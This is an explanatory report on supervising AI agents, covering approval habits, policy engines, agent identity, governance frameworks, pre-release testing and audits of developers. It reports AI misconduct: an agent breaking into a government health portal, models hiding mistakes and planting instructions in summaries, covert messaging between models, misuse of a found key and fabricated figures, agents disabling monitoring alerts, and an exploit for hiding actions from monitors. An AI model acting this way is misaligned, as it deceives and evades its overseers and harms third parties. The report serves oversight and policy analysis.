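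The same study looked at how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is sensible for code that they can restore from an earlier version, but it would be a poor way to supervise bank transfers, which are hard to reverse. Some of the difference may also arise because people who distrust the tool probably stop using it early.

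Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to a March 2026 post by Anthropic's engineers. This could mean that nearly all the requests were reasonable or that people had stopped reading them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, warns of the second possibility, which it calls consent fatigue. Criminals already exploit something similar by sending a victim repeated login requests until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can unintentionally train its user into the same habit. A shop could measure the problem by adding a few plainly wrong refunds to the queue each week and counting how many its staff approve.

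### Permissions and rules for whole sequences

The simplest way to reduce the number of approvals is to make some actions impossible. If the refund agent has no access to the supplier accounts, nobody has to check whether it is paying suppliers correctly. Such limits are more dependable than written instructions, which only make a bad action less likely. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when researchers had told it not to.

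Permission limits are hard to set well because an agent chooses how to carry out its task. With too few permissions it gets stuck, and with too many it may use a tool in a way nobody expected. The limits also don't account for the agent's earlier actions. An agent that is allowed to read a customer database and send email can leak the database, and ordinary access controls would allow that email just as they allow a routine reply.

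Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that take the earlier steps into account. In the refund shop, such a rule would work like this:

1. The model's output names an email to an outside address. Before sending it, the scaffold passes the proposed email to a separate program, the policy engine.
2. The engine also receives the agent's identity, the list of steps it has taken so far, and relevant facts about the business, such as which records are confidential.
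3. Each rule returns a probability that the action would break it. An email on its own might score close to zero, while an email to a stranger just after the agent has opened another customer's record would score much higher.
4. The engine lets the action through, blocks it or asks an employee, who sees the steps that led to the request.

In mathematical terms, each rule is a function

violation probability = f(agent, steps so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

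An ordinary permission is a special case that ignores the agent's earlier steps. Using probabilities lets a company add up its risk across many agents. If the engine allows 10,000 actions a day with an average violation probability of 0.1%, the company should expect about ten violations a day, even though each action looked safe.

The engine has to run outside the agent's own software, because an agent that can write and run code might otherwise avoid the check by writing a program that sends email directly. Even then, the rules cover only sequences that somebody thought of, and blocking one route may push the agent towards another. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments testing the proposal, and they count setting the probabilities accurately as an open problem. A shop could still get much of the benefit from a few simple yes-or-no rules, such as requiring approval for any outside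 email once the agent has read more than one customer's record.

### What an interface should show

An employee who has to approve or interrupt an agent depends on what the screen shows. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and picked out six features that regulators could require, much as several countries' laws already require an unsubscribe link in marketing emails:

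- a visible record of the agent's plans and actions;
- controls for pausing the agent or taking over from it;
- a "watch mode", in which the agent works on sensitive sites such as a bank's only under direct supervision;
- rules that users can write for themselves about when the agent must ask;
- a memory that users can read and correct;
- a display showing that the agent is confined to a sandbox and whether the sandbox is still intact.

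Companies already have reasons to offer some of these features, since users want to see progress and be able to stop the agent. Feng and colleagues therefore advise regulators to start with the features companies have least reason to provide. For example, many products display the agent's plan, but few report the state of the sandbox. This order makes sense, given how many agents in supposedly closed tests reached real systems in 2026.

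Designers of a stop button have to decide what happens to an action already under way. If an employee presses the button halfway through a refund, the agent could halt at once and leave the shop's accounts inconsistent, or finish the step and send money that the employee wanted to stop. Watch mode requires a person to wait for something to go wrong, and people doing any job like that can stop paying attention. Drivers who supervise Tesla's self-driving software can do so even with their hands on the wheel.

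Displays of an agent's reasoning are less trustworthy than displays of its actions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that its Astra model's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models. An employee deciding on a refund would do better to check the order, the photograph and the account number than to rely on the agent's reasoning.

### Logs and agent identity

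Reviewing an agent's work requires a log of what it did and under whose authority. Many people make such a log impossible by giving an agent their own password. If the agent then makes a bank transfer, the bank's records show that the customer made it, and nobody can later prove otherwise. Companies often give agents an API key instead, a string of characters that gives whoever holds it access to a service. The key doesn't show who is using it, and it may keep working for years after someone leaks it.

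Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose adapting existing identity standards so that each agent has credentials of its own. For a £40 refund, the process might run as follows:

1. The shop's identity system registers the agent under its own identifier and links it to the manager responsible for refunds.
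2. When a claim arrives, the system issues a token, a digital pass that expires after a few minutes. The token names the agent and the manager and allows one refund of up to £40 on one order.
3. The payment company checks that the token is genuine, still valid and large enough for the refund. It can also require proof that the sender holds a matching secret key, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it.
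4. The shop and the payment company each record the token with the transaction. If the refund was wrong, an investigator can trace it to the agent and then to the manager.
5. If the agent starts to misbehave, the shop cancels its identity, and the payment company refuses its next request.

In this example, the shop issues the agent's identity and the payment company checks it. Booth and colleagues leave open what else an identifier should record, and whether it should last for one task or for as long as the agent is in use. NIST's specialists point to emerging standards for delegation that narrow the authority passed on at each step. For instance, the refund agent could let a courier's agent look up one delivery without giving it the power to pay refunds.

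Blycha and colleagues point out that present protocols can prove that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to do so. A token in a company's name helps a defrauded customer only if somebody has checked that the company exists. The public registry that Blycha and colleagues are promoting is meant to provide that check.

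### NIST's initiative and Singapore's framework

CAISI, part of NIST, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Under the initiative, NIST will write voluntary guidelines to help industry agree on standards, support open protocols that let different companies' agents work together, and fund research on agent identity and security (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026).

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the identity project received more than 600 formal responses. The project was still collecting comments in November, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for superintelligence, now replaces "AI" on the page). It plans to produce a voluntary, practical guide with worked examples. The first phase covers agents inside organisations and excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. Starting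 with internal agents is reasonable because a company controls them and can experiment. But this leaves the online shop without guidance on how to handle refund claims from a stranger's agent.

Singapore moved faster. On 22 January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which guides companies that use agents, including agents they buy from someone else. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four aims as limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place and enabling users to act responsibly. Under the framework, companies should choose the points at which a person must approve an agent's actions, as FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) reports. They should also tell users what actions an agent can take, what data it can reach and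 what the users are responsible for.

The authority revised the framework in May after hearing from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The new version covers in more detail groups of agents, agents supplied by other companies, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Its case studies come from companies such as PwC, Tencent and Google, which have far more staff for this work than a small shop.

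The framework is voluntary, but companies are legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. The framework may therefore matter most after something goes wrong, when a company has to show that it took reasonable care.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal OpenAI evaluation and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and texts to reconstruct what followed.

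The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

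Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI discovered it almost eight weeks later, while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and took another four weeks to report it. It attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a public mailbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia opened the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and ordered an investigation that would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

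Several of the proposed controls would probably have failed here. A rule requiring approval for payments and deletions would not have applied, because the agent's task involved only looking things up. A list of permitted websites might well have included the portal, since it publishes the kind of statistics the agent needed. A rule that considered the agent's whole sequence of actions would have been more likely to work. After one agency refused it, the agent sent unusual commands to another. A monitor could reasonably have paused the agent after the refusal and asked a person what to do next.

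Reviewing old runs was far too slow, but it worked because OpenAI had kept the records and had staff to search them. If a private person had run the same agent on a downloaded model, nobody would have reviewed the runs or written to Canberra.

### What OpenAI's incident reports show

On 16 September, six days after that email, OpenAI published six cases of unexpected model behaviour, and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would report others. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes most of the six. The cases show how easily an agent can defeat supervisors who rely on its own account of what it did.

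During a long task, summaries replace the full record of an agent's work. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes from the user, including an instruction to invent missing historical data. OpenAI also found 27 summaries in which an unreleased research model had added instructions to disregard its normal constraints. A manager who read only the agent's final report would not have learned about any of these instructions, so the scaffold should save the full record somewhere the agent can't edit.

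In another case, models used an internal software repository as a message board, leaving requests and answers for one another across separate training runs. A monitor that examined each run separately could easily have missed the exchange.

Another model was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county when it found an API key that someone had left exposed online. It used the key without permission, still failed to get the figures, and made them up. Even perfect restrictions on the model's own credentials would not have prevented this, because the key belonged to someone else. In another incident, a model put a file on the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. In April 2026, an agent working with others on a spreadsheet uploaded the files to the public internet to share them, although the task called for local files only, according to The Indian Express'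 *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. An approval filter that covered only payments and deletions would have allowed both uploads.

Companies increasingly use other AI models to monitor agents, since people can't read that much output. AiNews reports that OpenAI had its GPT-5.4 model review tens of millions of internal coding runs and flag suspicious ones within 30 minutes. The system found every incident that employees had reported, along with others they had missed. Thirty minutes is fast enough to catch an agent partway through a day-long task, but too slow to stop an instant payment, which takes seconds. The monitors also need protection from the agents. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened its monitoring system and turned off alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

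An AI supervisor can also be fooled by the same people who fool the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office and lost money. Results there improved substantially after Anthropic used newer models and better oversight tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive. But when the same system moved to the Wall Street Journal's offices, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

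OpenAI's cases can't show how common such behaviour is, and the company says so. Its own safety leaders decide which incidents to investigate. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after others made them public. For example, OpenAI officials knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it. The reports are good evidence of how supervision can fail, but if another company published no reports, that would not be evidence that its agents behave better.

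### Who could answer for harm

Suppose the refund agent reads hidden instructions in a customer's message and wrongly pays out £4,000. Up to five parties had some control over what happened. The table shows who they would be if the shop used a closed model or ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

| Role | What it controls | Closed model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
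| Model developer | Training and release | The AI company | The AI company, which can't see how the shop uses the model |
| Modifier | Later fine-tuning | The AI company, or the shop through the company's service | The shop, or a stranger who published an altered copy |
| Host | Servers, filters and monitoring | The AI company or a cloud partner | The shop |
| Deployer | The agent's task, tools and limits | The shop | The shop |
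| User | Individual requests | The customer | The customer |

The customer who planted the instructions is most to blame but may have disappeared with the money. The shop is the next obvious party to hold responsible, because it chose to let the agent pay out £4,000 without approval. Courts have already been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In a 2024 Canadian case cited by Blycha and colleagues, Air Canada lost after arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

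The shop might reply that the model had a weakness that only its developer could have known about. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. The EU's AI Act divides duties among the provider of the model, the provider of the finished system and the deployer, and relies on each to pass information to the next. With agents, the deployer often knows too little about the model to predict what it will do, while the developer doesn't know what tools the deployer has connected to it. A fair starting point is to hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented. The developer would answer for a flaw it hid, a modifier for safeguards it removed, and the shop for the size of the payments it allowed.

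Self-hosting simplifies part of this, because the shop is both host and deployer and can't blame anyone else for missing filters. If it downloads a copy that a stranger has fine-tuned, it also takes on more than it may realise, because it may never learn who the stranger was or what else they changed.

A fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home is its modifier, host, deployer and user. The fraudster is clearly to blame, but the victims may have no way to find out who that person is.

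### Supervision without a provider

Most of the mechanisms in this section can work on a private machine if the owner wants them to, but they are much less effective if the owner doesn't.

| Mechanism | Honest shop with a self-hosted agent | Fraudster with a self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and permission limits | Work if the shop sets them | Victims can limit only what their own systems accept |
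| Rules for whole sequences | Work if the shop runs a policy engine | Victims can apply them to the messages and claims they receive |
| Interface requirements | Work while the shop keeps the features | The fraudster can remove them |
| Logs | Work, though the shop could alter its own copy | Only the victims' logs are available |
| Agent identity | The shop issues it and other companies check it | The fraudster can go without one or pose as a person |
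| Monitoring and account closure by an AI company | Not available | Not available |

An honest shop has to set up the safeguards a provider would otherwise handle, and skipping them is more convenient. NIST's specialists warn that people often run a local agent under their own user account, which gives it access to everything they can open and makes its actions look like theirs. A separate account and a sandbox would prevent much of this. Blycha and colleagues mention an Nvidia system that confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to isolate an agent that tries to get out. A shop with only one employee who understands computers may never set up anything so elaborate.

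The useful checks against the fraudster are those that other companies control. A payment company could refuse any agent without a verified identity, as Blycha and colleagues recommend for organisations in general. That would also turn away honest people's home-made agents, at least until identities become cheap and easy to get. The fraudster's agent could still log in as a human customer through an ordinary web browser, and the company may be unable to detect this.

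Shops can avoid depending on that distinction by putting limits on the transaction itself. For example, a shop could hold the first refund to any new account for a day and ask for the kettle back before paying. These rules apply equally to a person, a supervised agent and an unsupervised agent, but they also make honest customers wait.

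## Outside testing before release

Safeguards such as holding refunds for a day protect shops from agents already in use, but testing before release can keep a dangerous model out of circulation. Developers do most of this testing themselves and lose money when a launch is delayed, so governments and independent researchers have sought access to new models before release. For an open-weight model, test results can change the decision to release only if they arrive before the weights are published.

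### Forms of outside testing

Suppose an outside laboratory wants to test a company's finished model, which may be good at writing exploits. With voluntary access, the company lets the laboratory test the model on agreed terms and can ignore the findings. If a law requires testing, the company may still release the model after a bad result unless the law also sets a pass mark. With approval before release, also called licensing or preclearance, the company must wait for an authority's permission. In an audit, the auditors check whether the evidence supports the developer's own claims, such as that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent.

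| Form | What the outsider can see | What the outsider can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Nothing |
| Required testing | Whatever the law lists | A release that skips the test |
| Approval before release | Whatever the authority demands | The release itself |
| Audit of the developer's claims | Reports, and sometimes internal data, code and staff | Nothing, though a bad finding can embarrass the developer |
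| Testing published weights | The whole model, but not the developer's records | Nothing |

Anyone with enough hardware can test published weights without permission. Irregular and SaferAI didn't need Zhipu's consent to test GLM-5.2, and Zhipu had no right to edit what they wrote. Outsiders rarely have that freedom with a closed model, but they get it with an open-weight model only after release.

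A developer can narrow this gap without signing an agreement. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before publishing its weights, so it could have read the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI and withheld the weights. A longer interval between the two releases would have allowed more thorough tests.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI relies on voluntary access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, having already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release and do related research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that developers may provide versions with their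 safeguards reduced or removed. Without such versions, a model's refusals could prevent CAISI from measuring what the model can do, as happened to SaferAI with Opus 4.7.

CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations. It has described its evaluations of Chinese open-weight models most fully, so the public knows more about the government's opinion of DeepSeek than of the American models it tested in private. The agreements give CAISI no power to delay a launch, and they left out Meta and Nvidia, two of the main American companies that publish weights.

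### The June executive order

President Trump's executive order on frontier models added a second route. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is dated 2 June, and Lennett (2026) reported its release that day in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, says Trump signed it on 3 June. The Federal Register published the order on 5 June.

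The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. The earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order told agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking.
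2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

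The order puts the 30 days before the trusted partners' turn, so the public could wait longer than that, though news reports often describe the 30 days as the wait before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or an agent that breaks rules to finish its work, could score low on it and escape review. CAISI's formal role is small, because the order names its parent agency only as one of several bodies to consult. The order does not mention open-weight models, and it expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licence or preclearance.

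### The directive of 12 June

The Commerce Department took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market ten days after the signing and three days after the model's launch. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces the dispute to a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model past its safeguards) that the government thought adversaries might exploit. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

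Commerce used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said it could ensure compliance only by disabling both models for every customer. According to Recorded Future's *The Shift*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic reported blocking the jailbreak along with some harmless requests, and access returned the next day. By then customers had been without the models for almost three weeks.

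Commerce never clearly explained why this jailbreak justified the measure. Lawfare notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the decision. Under a consistent safety standard, officials would have had to ask the same questions about those other models.

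The directive worked quickly because Fable 5 is closed. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, people would have had three days to copy them, and the 90-minute deadline would have applied to a company that no longer controlled the model. Officials have to take any equivalent action against an open-weight model before publication, when they can rely only on test results.

### The unpublished August framework

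On 4 August White House staff showed industry representatives the finished framework for carrying out the June order. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the staff did not plan to publish it and that companies outside the meetings had to guess what it said. The public knows about the framework mainly from people briefed on its contents.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies review each model together and want a version close to the one the public will get. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix serious problems. During the review, the developer stores the model in a high-security environment, logs who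 uses it and limits its own employees' access.

The limits on employees could close a gap in other testing schemes. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies often use unreleased models internally, and that one such model was involved in the OpenAI agents' attacks on Hugging Face. A review that ends on launch day does not cover the months when the developer's own agents already run on the model. However, nobody outside the process knows how strict the limits are.

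Officials defend the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. National security is a convincing reason to hide the benchmark, since attackers could learn from it which skills worry the government, but a much less convincing reason to hide the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the text, arguing that final agency decisions are ordinary public records.

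Secrecy also reduces the value of a pass. A bank that hears the government has reviewed a model can't tell which abilities the reviewers tested, how thoroughly they tested them or what they would have rejected. A developer that wants to avoid review can't tell in advance whether its model is covered. Smaller laboratories told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", although the review was never meant as an endorsement.

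### Licensing in practice

Several commentators say that the United States now has a licensing system for frontier models, regardless of what the order says. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and he returned to the argument in Lawfare in October. The argument also has support on the right. Within weeks of the June order's signing, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as involuntary preapproval.

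Conner first cites the directive against Anthropic. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration reportedly gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Conner concludes that a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's product is not free to refuse the next request.

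A licensing system normally includes a duty to apply, a standard to meet, an official who decides and a penalty for going ahead without permission. In the summer of 2026, officials decided when GPT-5.6 could launch, and export controls served as the penalty. But no law creates a duty to apply, and if there is a standard, the public hasn't seen it. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

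The main legal counterargument, made by Just Security, is that the order cites no statute that would allow a permit system, so courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one. This is a good reason to doubt that officials could openly refuse a licence under the order. But Commerce used separate export powers to stop Fable 5. A developer with 90 minutes to comply also has no time to get a court hearing, and if a developer agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, a judge has little to review.

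Conner's claim therefore fairly describes how the government treated two leading companies in June and July, but it is less certain as a description of the system since August. Both cases came before the framework was finished. One involved a company that the administration was already fighting, and the other delayed a broad launch by about two weeks. No public case shows officials using the framework to reject a model. Conner (2026) acknowledges in *The Many Open Questions* that much about the framework remains unknown.

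If it is a licensing system, it lacks the usual protections. A company that loses a broadcasting licence can read the rules and appeal. Conner imagines an administration secretly granting early access to one party's national committee before an election and denying it to the other. Nothing in the public rules would prevent this. Extending the system to open weights would also raise a free-speech problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing of them should include free-speech protections either way.

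### Whether the framework covers open models

The framework presented on 4 August excluded open models and stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once released. But officials told industry representatives at the same meetings that they might add open models later, as Mitchell reported the next day. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

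No one has publicly confirmed since then that it did. In mid-October Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). As of early December, inclusion remains a reported plan. Meta has meanwhile published the weights of Muse Spark Open, and outsiders can't tell whether the framework applied to it.

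### The Muse Spark test case

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes this case by comparing two versions of one model. He reports that during a hacking test of the closed version, Muse Spark 1.1, a set-up mistake by the testing company Irregular gave the model internet access, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, 27 days after making the model available through its API.

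At the time, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting 1.2 from tests that 1.1 would face. The two models could have the same tendency to attack outsiders, and publishing the weights, a separate business decision, wouldn't remove that tendency.

The dates make this comparison stronger than MacCarthy presents it. When Meta disclosed the incident, it could still restrict or withdraw Muse Spark 1.1. If the model had been open-weight, people would already have been downloading it for 27 days, and Meta couldn't have withdrawn those copies. There is therefore more reason to test an open-weight version early.

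But the example does not fit the federal review as well as MacCarthy suggests. The order's benchmark measures hacking ability, while Muse Spark 1.1's failure was in how it behaved. A model with modest skills might pass the benchmark and still attack a stranger's website if a test went wrong. Bringing open models into the framework would catch this kind of failure only if reviewers also tested how agents behave.

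### Objections to including open models

A common objection is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. Testing models without their safeguards, as CAISI's agreements already allow, answers this objection better than MacCarthy's reply that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weak because a closed model's owner can monitor the fine-tuning it sells and end it, and distillation produces a different model and leaves the original's filters in place.

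Critics also point out that the developers who worry Washington most have no reason to volunteer. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". If only American companies submitted their open models, Chinese ones could reach the market sooner. But two experts quoted in the same article think exempting open models already favours Chinese developers, because so many of the best open models are theirs.

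MacCarthy would require every developer to pass the review before entering the American market, which would also give the United States leverage in safety talks with China. This would replace voluntary access with mandatory approval before release. It would also depend on keeping rejected models off American hosts such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. These companies do have to obey American law, as MacCarthy says, but private copies of a rejected model would remain usable.

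Delay has a cost as well. Supporters of the exemption want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reads it as a sign that the administration wants the same. Take the earlier example of a model with 10 units of benefit a month for a year and a 10% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. If a one-month review detects a dangerous model with probability d, the expected gain is

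0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × (1 − d) × (110 − 1,000) = 10 + 89d

Publishing at once has an expected gain of 20, so the review is worthwhile if it detects more than about 11% of dangerous models. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even a rather poor test can justify a month's delay when the possible harm is large. The same delay would not be worthwhile for a small model with almost no chance of causing serious harm. This favours the reported plan to include open models only if they are at the frontier.

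Testing closed models might also give enough warning about open-weight models. The NTIA said in 2024 that closed models were good indicators for open ones. The method works for Chinese models as long as they trail the closed frontier by several months. It gives no warning when an American company releases a frontier model with open weights.

Incentives could persuade some of these companies to submit their models for testing voluntarily. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, provided they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. This would give American companies a reason to submit open models that the current framework doesn't cover, but the release schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to pass them.

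### METR's audits

Testing shows what a model can do under chosen conditions, and an audit can also check the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument into numbered claims, including that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that undetected serious misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the forms of misalignment most likely to remain. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, which provides little independent scrutiny.

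METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

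If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, this agreement doesn't extend to more capable models, and each of those needs a new safety argument. METR also calls the review relatively lightweight, because the reviewers saw only the internal version of the report and not the data behind it.

METR had much better access for its next review. Over about 11 weeks, it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers could not have learned this from Anthropic's report without someone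 checking the data.

From 21 July to 11 August, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to audit the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and a possible way for coding agents to act with all of their user's permissions. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI said that it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the auditors did not verify this.

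| Audit | What the auditors saw | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact the review; redacted nothing |
| Anthropic, automated research | Internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| OpenAI, monitoring | Code, documents and some technical staff | Could redact; the auditors could not independently disclose redactions |

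The right to disclose redactions lets readers tell a clean finding from a censored one. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic restricted the November work, and that its redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. A developer can protect legitimate secrets, including details of flaws it hasn't fixed, and still let the auditor say that something important is missing.

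No release depended on these audits. METR's November review appeared nearly four months after the date it assessed, and by then Anthropic had newer models. That delay is tolerable when an audit covers a company's monitoring system, because the company can repair the system at any time. An audit of a decision to publish weights would have to finish before publication. It would also examine different evidence, above all whether the developer had tested the most dangerous version of the model that others could make.

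### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord that commits all six companies to audits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

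The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so two companies could both claim to have passed an audit after very different examinations. The signers agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards.

On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for some of these steps, according to CNA.

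| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

If a company waits until the deadlines to hire its auditor and hold its board meeting, the auditor has one month before the meeting. METR's study of Anthropic's research data took about 11 weeks, and two researchers spent three weeks on just OpenAI's monitoring system. Boards will therefore probably have little outside evidence at their first reviews.

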